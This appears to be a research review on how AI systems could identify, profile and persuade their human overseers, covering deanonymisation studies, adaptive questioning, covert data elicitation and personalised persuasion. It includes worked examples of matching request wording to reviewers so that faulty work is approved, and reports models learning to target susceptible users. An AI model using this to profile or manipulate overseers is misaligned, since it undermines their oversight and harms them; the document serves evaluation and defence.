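When a training text includes its writer's name, as a signed article or forum post does, the model can link the writer's habits to that name, just as it links "arvo" to Australians. These include habits of style, such as punctuation and sentence length, and of subject, such as the problems the writer keeps returning to.

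Models' explanations of their answers usually mention both style and content. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, with 93% confidence. It cited fragments without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks, along with a theme typical of Oates. It also named the reviewer of a paper on whether economic growth makes countries happier. The reviewer had mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist position on long-run growth, which only a few people would fit. British spelling and slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of them. A model's explanation isn't always its real reason for an answer, so these accounts are suggestive at best.

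An imitation experiment gives better evidence that models store a person's habits under their name. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 separately and asked who had written it. Among 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 had rated as familiar and whose real comments it had recognised, it named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45%. It never did so for 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, they may be too exaggerated to fool a human reader. But Opus 5.5 must have learned something about the users it named in training, because the prompt contained none of their writing.

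### Inferring facts and searching for a match

A model can also identify people it doesn't recognise, by inferring facts about them and searching for somebody who fits. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, usernames, personal links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

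The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews from a set of 125 that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form, in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI in their research. From the 33 interviews that discussed past projects, the agent appears to have identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Still, an overseer who explains a project to an AI system with web access is in much the same position as those scientists.

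To measure the method at scale, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The process has four steps:

1. A model extracts facts from each person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns each set of facts into a list of numbers and finds the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest.
3. A model picks the most likely match from those 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice.
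4. The stronger model states its confidence, and the system discards any match below a chosen level.

With that level set high enough for 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the people. Without the third step it found 4.4%, and an older method that compares fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%. Expanding the pool from 1,000 accounts to all 89,000 made the task somewhat harder, lowering recall at 90% precision from 68% to 55%.

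How much a person revealed made a bigger difference. In another test, the system had to match people's comments in a general film forum to their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All these figures probably overstate recall for people who want to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links their forum account to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and probably posts more freely about their job and home town.

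Memorisation may also have helped, since the models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers doubt that it explains everything, because more reasoning improved the results. But Desai and colleagues later showed that more reasoning also helps a model recall people it has only partly memorised, which seems to weaken that argument.

### How many bits identify a person

Each bit of information halves the number of people who could have written a message. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. A fact that is true of a share p of the candidates supplies log₂(1/p) bits. About one person in 1,600 lives in Melbourne. If a remark about a hook turn is enough to establish that the writer lives there, it supplies nearly 11 bits, leaving about 22 bits to find.

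Bits from different facts add up only if the facts are unrelated. For example, the fact that somebody lives in Australia adds no information to the fact that they live in Melbourne.

Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans, a result that Lermen and colleagues cite. There are about 40,000 ZIP codes and about 29,000 possible birth dates in 80 years, so the three facts can supply up to about 31 bits (15 + 15 + 1). Picking out one American takes about 28. Some people can't be singled out this way because ZIP codes vary a lot in population, and residents of a crowded one may share a date of birth and gender.

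Picking one overseer from a known team of 16 takes four bits of information if everyone writes equally often. The message "can you redo the colour scale this arvo" could supply all four if the team had exactly one Australian, since "arvo" is Australian slang for afternoon, but almost none if all 16 were Australian. If one member writes half of the messages, identifying the writer takes about three bits on average, and a model that always names that member is right half the time.

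A system that has the team's names therefore needs 29 fewer bits to identify the writer than one that has to search the world. The overseers also don't need to be famous, because the system can compare a new message with each member's earlier ones. This comparison can be simple. The prompt in Wang and Luo's *ECHO* (2026) gives a model an anonymous peer review and a candidate's reply to reviewers of their own paper. The model rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that one person wrote both, considering expertise and habits such as hedging, punctuation and stock polite phrases. Comparing a message with a team of 16 this way would take 16 short calls to a model.

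### How recognition tests mislead

The model's prompt may already contain the writer's identity. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written. They then ran nearly all their tests through the companies' programming interfaces, which give the model only the instructions and the text.

Claude Code also made Fable 5.2 less willing to answer. The model gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, compared with 14 through the programming interface. A tester who counted those 323 as failures would mistake refusal for inability. This matters for oversight because a model that declines to name a writer may still have recognised them.

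A model can sometimes identify a writer from the subject matter alone, without recognising their style. The researchers took 34 new papers about language that Pangram had labelled human, told Opus 5.5 only what each paper was about, and asked it to name one senior and one junior researcher who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract, compared with 76% when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it. Much of a high score on papers may therefore reflect knowledge of who works on which problems.

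Reviews are different because many people could have reviewed a given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself. But the review's subject matter can also contain clues to who wrote it. In 106 of the 1,559 published reviews, the reviewers cited their own work, often with their name in the citation. Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers and 17% of the others.

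When the list of candidates is short, a model can often include the right author by chance. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors with similar interests. When the researchers kept only the candidates that the model rated likely enough, about two remained on average, and the true author was among them in 61.6% of cases. Picking two of the five at random would include the true author about 40% of the time.

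Famous writers inflate a score even more. Desai and colleagues' stories included 15 by five authors with over a million ratings each on the book site Goodreads, and Fable 5.2 named the right author for all 15. It did so for 4% of the 71 stories by authors with no Goodreads profile. A tester could get almost any score between 4% and 100% by choosing different magazines. The 55% for ICML likewise depends on who reviewed for the conference, and the model could score close to zero on a team of overseers who have never published.

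Most overseers' messages are also far shorter than anything in these tests. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. It named the writer of 68% of the ordinary private reviews that the researchers and students contributed, but 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries by senior reviewers. Nobody has shown that a model can recognise someone from a message like "looks fine, but rerun the second test", though 50 such messages from the same person may contain as much evidence as one long review.

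A test for a real team could have several overseers review the same piece of work, so that the subject can't reveal who is writing. The tester would remove names and account details and ask the model to match each comment to a person, first from the team list alone and then with earlier messages from every member. The baseline is the share of comments written by the most active member, because a model could get that score by always guessing that person. Repeating the test with one, ten and fifty messages per person would show about how many messages the model needs to tell the writers apart.

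## Testing a model that chooses its own questions

Most tests so far have measured passive inference. In an adaptive interaction, a model can ask about whatever it is still unsure of, and one reply may then be more informative than the previous fifty. Anyone testing this ability has to judge the model's questions as well as its guesses, and know how often people answer untruthfully.

### How to choose the next question

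The standard method comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about planning experiments. You keep a probability for each possible value of the trait. You work out how much the answer to each possible question would reduce your uncertainty on average. Then you ask the question with the largest average reduction, update the probabilities and repeat.

Suppose it is July, and an overseer is equally likely to work in a company's Melbourne, Sydney, London or New York office.

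| Question | Cities where the answer is yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it winter where you are? | Melbourne, Sydney | 1 bit |
| Do people drive on the left there? | Melbourne, Sydney, London | 0.81 bits |
| Do cars make hook turns there? | Melbourne | 0.81 bits |
| Are there restaurants near your office? | All four | 0 bits |

The winter question is the best one to ask first because either answer leaves two cities. The driving question would identify the city if the answer were no, but three times out of four it leaves three cities.

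The best second question depends on the reply. If it is summer, the overseer is in London or New York, and the driving question now gives a full bit of information. If it is winter, the driving question gives no information, because people drive on the left in both Melbourne and Sydney, but the hook turn question distinguishes the two. Two questions are therefore always enough for a model that adapts, while no fixed pair from the table can identify all four cities.

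Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the formula for the expected information gain of a question x:

EIG(x) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | trait)

H is uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no answer with probability p of being yes, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The first H is how unsure you are about the answer now. The second H is how unsure you would still be if you knew the trait, averaged over the trait's possible values. In the table, the trait determines the answer, so the second H is zero.

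That second term penalises questions whose answers vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of guessing the identity of a famous man born in the 20th century. The answer to whether he is European has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, and 0.17 would remain if you knew who he was, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an uncertainty of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because hardly anybody knows this about, for example, Elvis Presley. A method that used only the first term would rate the two questions about equally.

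The same term accounts for misleading answers. If people answer the winter question wrongly a tenth of the time, through carelessness or on purpose, the second term rises to 0.47 and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. After a yes, Melbourne and Sydney each have a probability of 45%, and London and New York keep 5% each. If the overseer then says that cars make hook turns there, with the same risk of error, Melbourne reaches 88% instead of 100%. Becoming nearly certain would take an average of at least about four such questions instead of two, and it would be impossible if people answered at random.

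This calculation assumes that the model realistically estimates how often people give false answers. A model that treats every answer as true will rule out the right city after one lie, and later answers can't restore it. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Rephrasing a question will catch a careless slip, but someone who lied will probably repeat the lie.

Choosing the best question one round at a time can also miss a good plan, because a question that reveals little now may make a very revealing one possible later. In *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, Chopra and Shah (2025) had a language model build a tree of possible questions and answers and searched it several rounds ahead. In medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, their system succeeded 12% more often on average than the best earlier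 method and made about a tenth as many calls to the model for planning.

### How many items adaptive questionnaires save

Psychologists apply the same idea in computerised adaptive tests. Someone who agrees that they like meeting strangers might next see a statement about giving speeches, while someone who disagrees might see one about answering the phone.

The saving can be calculated with the Rasch model, the simplest model of such tests. A statement provides p(1 − p) units of information about a person who has a chance p of agreeing with it. That is 0.25 if p is 50%, but only 0.09 if p is 90%. The standard error of the person's score is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.5 requires a total of 4. Reaching that total takes 16 statements with a 50% chance of agreement or 45 with a 90% chance. A fixed questionnaire shows everybody the same statements,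 so some of them will provide little information about any particular person.

Adaptive versions of long personality questionnaires commonly need about half as many items for similar precision. In mental health, the reduction can look far larger. The CAT-DI, an adaptive test for depression, uses about 12 items on average, and its scores correlate at 0.95 with those from its full bank of 389. The advantage would probably be much smaller against a fixed questionnaire made from the best 12 items, which is a fairer comparison because no clinic would ask all 389 and many of them overlap.

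In these tests, people pick an answer from a list. Comparing possible questions is much harder with free text, because the software first has to predict what someone might write. Choudhury and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their model to multiple-choice questions. A chatbot that asks open questions can't compare them as easily, but an open reply can reveal several traits at once.

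### How well language models choose

Twenty Questions is a popular test because its information limit is clear. Each yes/no answer provides at most one bit, so 20 answers could in principle pick out one thing from about a million.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, with a language model giving the answers. They compared ordinary prompting with software that does the calculation above. It has the model list candidates, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, has the model propose questions, and calculates each question's expected gain from the model's probabilities. The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer by the end of the game.

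| | Ordinary prompting | Told to reason before each question | With the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 62% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 49% | 64% |

Across all the models and categories, the calculation raised success by an average of 37.4 percentage points over ordinary prompting.

GPT-4o's main weakness was failing to keep track of what it had already learned. When the researchers removed the step that checks candidates against earlier answers, its success on animals fell to 25%, well below ordinary prompting. When they kept that step but let GPT-4o choose the question itself, success was 70%. A model that asks poor questions on its own may therefore ask good ones with the right software, and an evaluator who tests it only without that software could seriously underestimate the risk.

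Inferring preferences is closer to profiling an overseer, because a preference doesn't determine every answer. In a second experiment, the models could ask five multiple-choice questions to work out the film tastes of each of 200 invented users. The full calculation led to better recommendations than ordinary prompting, but a version without the second term of the formula, which allows for unpredictable answers, did not. Allowing for such answers therefore matters more with tastes than with animals.

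Developers can also train a model to ask good questions without extra software. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate a program that does the Bayesian calculation. In one task, a simulated user's taste in films depended on eight hidden weights, one for each attribute of a film. The model could ask ten questions about which of two films the user preferred, then recommended one of 40 other films. Before training, its recommendations were no better than random picks. After training, they ranked on average about 10% of the way down the user's list, compared with 16% for the best language model previously reported on the task. In a game of guessing one word out of 40, training cut the average number of attempts from 32 to 3.4.

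Some of the trained models gathered useful answers but then failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Training models to write down their current estimates as they went fixed much of this problem. If an evaluator can read a model's private notes, finding running estimates of a user's traits there would be strong evidence of profiling.

Researchers disagree about whether the skill carries over to new tasks. Li and colleagues found little transfer to a type of task left out of training. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues rewarded a model's reasoning whenever it led to a question with a high expected gain (*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). Training this way on Twenty Questions improved the model's performance on new categories and on Medi-Q, a test built from clinical conversations. The results may differ because Li and colleagues taught a model to copy a program's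 moves, while Kriz and colleagues trained the reasoning behind each move. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also uses Twenty Questions for training, because good play requires planning how to divide up the possibilities before guessing, and many other tasks need the same planning.

Transfer matters because developers have good commercial reasons to teach models to ask questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that over half of 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant lacked important information. Seven models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases. After the researchers trained one model to ask, it drew out missing information for over 88% of vague requests. If this kind of training also makes a model better at working out facts about the user, developers could improve that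 ability without intending to.

### Where models still go wrong

Models newer than GPT-4o still have trouble judging how much they need to find out. For *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems with missing information and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models nearly always noticed that something was missing. But in logic puzzles that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too early. Developers have since released stronger models, so these weaknesses may now be smaller.

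In Twenty Questions, the models' uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because they had trouble telling the last few candidates apart. Similarly, a model might soon establish that an overseer is an Australian programmer, but struggle to tell which of the team's three Australian programmers it is talking to.

Huang and colleagues also gave the same finished conversations to different models and asked each for the answer. Stronger models identified it more often. Evaluators can do the same by saving every transcript and having the strongest available model read them all. If that model can infer a trait that the original model couldn't, the questions were good enough, but the original model interpreted the answers poorly.

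A model may also score well without learning much from its questions. On Medi-Q, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the opening information alone. A test with overseers should therefore record the model's guess before the first round, when it may already have an email address or a job title to base the guess on.

The evidence on whether longer conversations help seems contradictory. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares 13 models on 38 tasks in which a simulated client reveals important information gradually. Success had a correlation of only 0.07 with the number of rounds, but 0.87 with ratings of how well targeted and logically ordered the questions were. However, most models averaged between three and five rounds, which is too narrow a range to show whether 20 would help. In Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, the correlation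 between rounds and success rose from 0.19 when one fact was missing to 0.66 in the hardest problems. Profiling an overseer on several traits is more like a problem with many missing facts.

### Asking without being obvious

The games also leave out the fact that people may wonder why a chatbot is asking. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) asked models to find out one yes/no fact about a user while chatting about something unrelated. For example, a model had to chat about fishing and learn whether the user was particular about audio equipment. People recruited online played the users, following short invented profiles. The model spoke eight times after its opening line.

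At least two of three independent readers agreed on the user's answer in 82% of GPT-4o's chats, 84% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 92% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But the models achieved this without any abrupt remarks in only 12%, 0% and 2% of chats, respectively. People given the same task also did so in 12% of chats. Some abrupt remarks came from continuing to discuss the subject after the user had answered.

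This was a hard version of the task, because the researchers matched facts and topics at random and a model failed if it made one awkward remark. The models also date from 2024. In the personality experiment by Peters and colleagues, users rated the chatbot that was secretly assessing them as fairly natural. Personality comes up more easily in a chat about someone's life than headphones do in one about fishing. An overseer's age or politics may be just as hard to work into a discussion of a failed test, but their patience or attention to detail would fit naturally.

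### A hidden profiler talking to simulated people

Staab and colleagues tested a chatbot with the open task of being an engaging companion and the hidden task of finding out where the user lived and their age and sex. In each round, it privately summarized what it had learned before writing its reply.

The researchers thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. Each simulated user had an invented profile, an example based on the hardest Reddit comments, and instructions not to reveal the private details. Across 224 conversations with 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. The table compares the chatbot's scores with GPT-4's scores on real Reddit posts.

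| | Hidden profiler, simulated users | Reading Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| Age | 49.6% | 78.3% |
| Sex | 67.9% | 97.8% |

Staab and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but the profiler's scores are 26 to 30 percentage points lower. This gap doesn't mean that asking questions made the model worse, because the Reddit scores cover only people whose traits a human reader could work out, and those people weren't trying to hide anything.

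The experiment lacks a comparison with a chatbot that has no hidden task and talks to the same simulated users, so we can't tell how much the questions added to what the users would have revealed anyway. The 68% accuracy for sex is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing if the profiles were evenly split. The location score is more impressive because the chatbot had to name the place without a list of options.

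The test used only 20 profiles, with about 11 conversations each. If conversations about the same profile tend to turn out alike, the margin of error on the location score could be nearly 20 points either way, rather than the 6 points expected with 224 separate people.

Using GPT-4 for both roles could bias the result in either direction. The simulated users might drop hints that GPT-4 associates with a 40-year-old from Glasgow, which would make them easy for GPT-4 to interpret. But a person might get tired or start enjoying the conversation and forget to be careful, which won't happen to a model instructed to keep a secret.

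### A trial with 502 people

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested real people in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigning 502 of them to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot combined one of three open models with one of four approaches. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct ones asked for it openly, others helped with the user's request before asking, and the sympathetic ones also offered support and reassurance. The researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot and explained its real purpose afterwards.

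More than 90% of people disclosed personal data to the information-seeking chatbots. As a separate baseline, the researchers offered people an optional form before the chat, in exchange for a more personalised conversation, and only 24% gave any data on it. Over 80% of chatbot users answered every request, compared with 6% for the form. But an optional form is easy to skip, so the gap may come more from the awkwardness of ignoring a question than from any special skill of the model.

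The chatbot approaches that got the most information from people also got the most false answers. Of 70 people who admitted giving false information, Zhan and colleagues could check 41 against the recruitment site's records, and 40 of those had given false data.

| Chatbot | Amount of personal data disclosed | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| Help first | About the same as direct | 17 |
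| Sympathetic | Less, but well above ordinary | 4 |
| Ordinary | Very little | 3 |

The last column doesn't give each chatbot's rate of lying, because people who disclosed very little had fewer chances to give false data that the researchers could check. But people who used the sympathetic chatbot also reported giving false data no more often than those who used the ordinary one. The two chatbots got similar ratings for trust and for whether their questions were relevant and justified. Users saw the sympathetic chatbot as the least risky of the three information-seeking ones. Nobody reported discomfort with it, while discomfort appeared in 33.6% of conversations with the direct one.

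The study counted the pieces of information that people disclosed, which can rank the chatbots in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, a direct chatbot gets ten answers to evenly balanced yes/no questions, and 30% of them are false. By the formula above, each answer is worth 0.12 bits, for a total of 1.2 bits. If a sympathetic chatbot gets only five answers but 5% are false, each is worth 0.71 bits, for a total of 3.6 bits, which is three times as much information from half as many answers.

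Giving a vague answer protects people less than lying does. One participant said only that they were between 21 and 25, which would be nearly as useful as an exact age for most purposes. The trial also didn't measure what the models could have inferred from everything else people wrote.

The amount of personal data users disclosed depended partly on the model. The largest, Llama 3 70B, got the most, though some users complained that it asked several questions at once. The Mistral model typically asked for personal information in the first two or three rounds, then gradually shifted to only answering the user. A tester who saw users disclose little to that chatbot might think they were cautious, when the model had stopped asking.

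### Testing round by round, with people on their guard

Neither test measures how accuracy changes from one round to the next. Staab and colleagues report one score for their conversations as a whole, and Zhan and colleagues count disclosures over a single session. If a model is right 60% of the time at the end, an evaluator still can't tell whether it took three rounds or 30 to get there, and needs that number to estimate how many rounds an overseer can safely have.

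The guessing games offer a way to measure it. After every turn, Choudhury and colleagues took the model's current best guess without adding it to the conversation, so that guessing couldn't affect the next question. A test with people could do the same and also ask for a probability for each possible value. The information gained in a round is then

log₂ (probability of the true value after the round / probability before it)

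In the example with four offices, a truthful answer about the winter raises the probability of the right city from 25% to 45%, a gain of 0.85 bits. A false answer lowers it to 5%, a loss of 2.32 bits. If one answer in ten is false, the average gain is 0.53 bits, the same as the expected gain calculated earlier. If the measured gain on real overseers is well below the expected gain, the model probably gives answers too much weight or is overconfident.

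In *Dialogue Telemetry*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026) add a way to detect when a line of questioning is no longer productive. Their measure rises when a system keeps returning to the same subject within a few rounds and gets similar answers that add little information. They tested it on simulated search-and-rescue interviews and designed it to detect stalls without diagnosing their cause. With an overseer, a stall could mean that the person is refusing to answer or that the model has run out of good questions, so someone would still have to read the transcript.

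There is even less evidence on guarded people. Staab and colleagues studied simulated users instructed to keep their details private, and Zhan and colleagues studied real people who had no warning. Trained overseers would presumably disclose less than either group if a system asked their age or where they live.

Overseers can't avoid questions about the work, however. A model can show an overseer two versions of a summary and ask which is better. The request is reasonable, and the overseer has a duty to answer it honestly. Each answer reveals a little about what the overseer looks for, as the choices between films did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Ten comparisons were enough there to find a film near the top of the simulated user's list, although that user answered with perfect consistency and a real reviewer wouldn't. Training people to be discreet about their private lives wouldn't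 stop a model from learning about them this way.

A proper test would randomly assign overseers doing real review work to one of three versions of the same model. One version would choose its own questions, another would work through a fixed list, and the last would ask only what the task required. Comparing the first two would show how much adapting the questions to the answers adds, which none of the experiments with people has isolated. The test would also warn half of the overseers in each group that the model might be profiling them, to measure how much being on guard helps.

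## Deciding which traits could be exploited

Knowing that an overseer is extraverted helps a system influence them only if the messages that work on extraverts differ from those that work on other people. Statisticians call this an interaction between the trait and the message, meaning that the message's effect depends on the trait. Many traits predict how people behave without changing the effect of anything a system might write to them.

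Two hypothetical companies show the difference. In each, half the reviewers are trusting and half are wary, and an AI system can word its requests for approval in two ways. The table shows the share of faulty work that reviewers approve.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| First company, trusting reviewers | 60% | 50% |
| First company, wary reviewers | 40% | 30% |
| Second company, trusting reviewers | 60% | 40% |
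| Second company, wary reviewers | 40% | 60% |

In the first company, trust strongly predicts approval, but wording A works better on everybody. A system that knew nothing about the reviewers could use A every time and do just as well as one that knew them all. In the second company, either wording gets 50% of faulty work approved on average, while matching the wording to the reviewer gets 60%. The general formula is

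gain from knowing the trait = average success with the best message for each person − success with the best single message for everyone

which comes to zero in the first company and ten percentage points in the second.

Mistakes in inference reduce the gain. If *a* is the share of reviewers the system is right about, matching gets 60*a* + 40(1 − *a*) percent of faulty work approved. GPT-4's ratings after 15 rounds of directed questions would put about 65% of people on the correct side of the median for a personality trait. That would bring approval to 53%, a gain of three percentage points instead of ten. With ratings from ordinary assistant conversations, the gain would be less than one point.

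Knowing a trait can help a system choose its targets even if the trait doesn't change which message works. In the first company, sending all the faulty work to trusting reviewers would raise the approval rate from 50% to 60%. Knowing the trait can also help a system that chooses when to attempt influence at all, because an attempt on the wrong person may get it caught.

### Messages matched to personality

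The best-known evidence for an interaction comes from advertising. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, one for each end of a personality trait. Participants said which advert in each pair they found more effective, then filled in a 30-item Big Five questionnaire.

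In the larger of these experiments, with 471 people, scoring one standard deviation higher in extraversion was associated with a preference for the extraverted advert that was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling some participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no significant difference.

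A mismatched advert may put people off, so preferring a matched advert to a mismatched one doesn't show that matching beats a generic advert. Only the last experiment compared matched and generic adverts directly. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, picked each person's most extreme trait out of three, and had ChatGPT write adverts to suit it. Each person rated a matched and a generic advert for a weekend in Rome, and another pair for Nike trainers.

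The tailored Rome advert scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than the generic one. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 56% of people would have preferred it. People also said they would pay $58 more for the trip. Neither difference was significant for the trainers. The generic adverts came from a one-line prompt, so a generic advert developed with more effort might have done as well as the tailored one.

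Nobody in these experiments bought anything. When 320 people each saw only one version of a message, matching still made it seem more persuasive, but it had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate. Overall, 20 of the 33 effects Matz and colleagues tested were significant, and the effects on money measures tended to be weaker than those on ratings. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also measured ratings, and found that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their openness.

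The advertisers in these experiments had questionnaire scores. A system that infers personality from conversation has much less accurate estimates, and the matching effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between those estimates and questionnaire scores. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.54 for extraversion when it was secretly assessing people, which reduces the effect from 0.29 to about 0.16. As an ordinary assistant it reached only 0.09, which reduces the effect to 0.03, too small to be of much use.

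Agreeableness showed no interaction in any of the experiments that tested it, even though it seems the obvious trait to exploit in an overseer. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may respond more to persuasion of every kind. If so, agreeableness, like trust in the first company, could help a system choose whom to approach but not what to write.

### Debates with and without personal data

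A model has more chances to use personal information in a conversation than in an advert. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in short debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind received demographic data about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time.

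That figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of having the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates what the data added. The original article called this difference significant, but the researchers had made a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%.

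The 64.4% is the odds of 1.812 to 1 written as a percentage. By the same conversion, the corrected result means that GPT-4 with personal data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. So the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal data and with none. People who cite the experiment as proof that personalisation works are usually citing the comparison with humans.

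### Models that learn whom to target

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the trait and told the model to use it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to single out susceptible users without being told to. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to get good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot therapist. Most simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but some gave them for encouragement to continue the harmful behavior.

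When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and went on giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because test conversations rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The model could tell the users apart because it received a short description of each one, and the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they tried other cues. In one version, the only cue was the user's favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded harmful advice, and those who liked blue didn't. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had the gullible users. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model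 more careful at first.

The colour experiment makes it much harder to list exploitable traits in advance. There is no known psychological reason why liking red would make someone easier to exploit, but a model can learn to use any feature that predicts which behaviour gets rewarded. An evaluator who checks only for the Big Five traits could miss a model that has learned to treat overseers differently according to their time zone or how they format their comments.

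In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users were susceptible, so the model's behaviour gave about 0.23 bits of information about which kind of user it was talking to. If only 2% had been susceptible and these rates had stayed the same, 93% of the harmful conversations would have been with users who weren't susceptible. Williams and colleagues expect the rates would change, because the model would have more to lose by guessing wrongly.

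All these users were simulated, and a language model produced their ratings. The experiments show that training can produce this kind of targeting when some users reward harmful behaviour, but they did not measure how many real people would reward it. They also did not test whether a real person's messages would contain cues as clear as the ones the researchers wrote.

Some evidence suggests that a trained program can steer real people. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a network to imitate how people play a simple game with two options. They then trained an adversary to make players favour one option by deciding which choices to reward. It had to attach the same number of rewards to each option. Over repeated trials, real players chose the target option about 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without steering. The adversary responded to each player's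 recent choices and exploited how people in general learn from rewards, so it didn't need to know about any lasting trait. The game was also much simpler than reviewing someone's work.

### Why personal data may add little

Experiments on political persuasion have been larger than those on advertising, and they give less support to personalisation. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, using personal data for some of them. Messages tailored to the right person moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, less than the 6.2 points for messages that used no personal data, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

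Hackenburg and other colleagues then compared personalisation with other ways to make a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of persuasion strategy in the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation added less than one percentage point, while having a conversation instead of sending a single message added about three points with GPT-4o.

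The best AI systems now persuade better than human experts, and personalisation doesn't seem to be the reason. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with several groups, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

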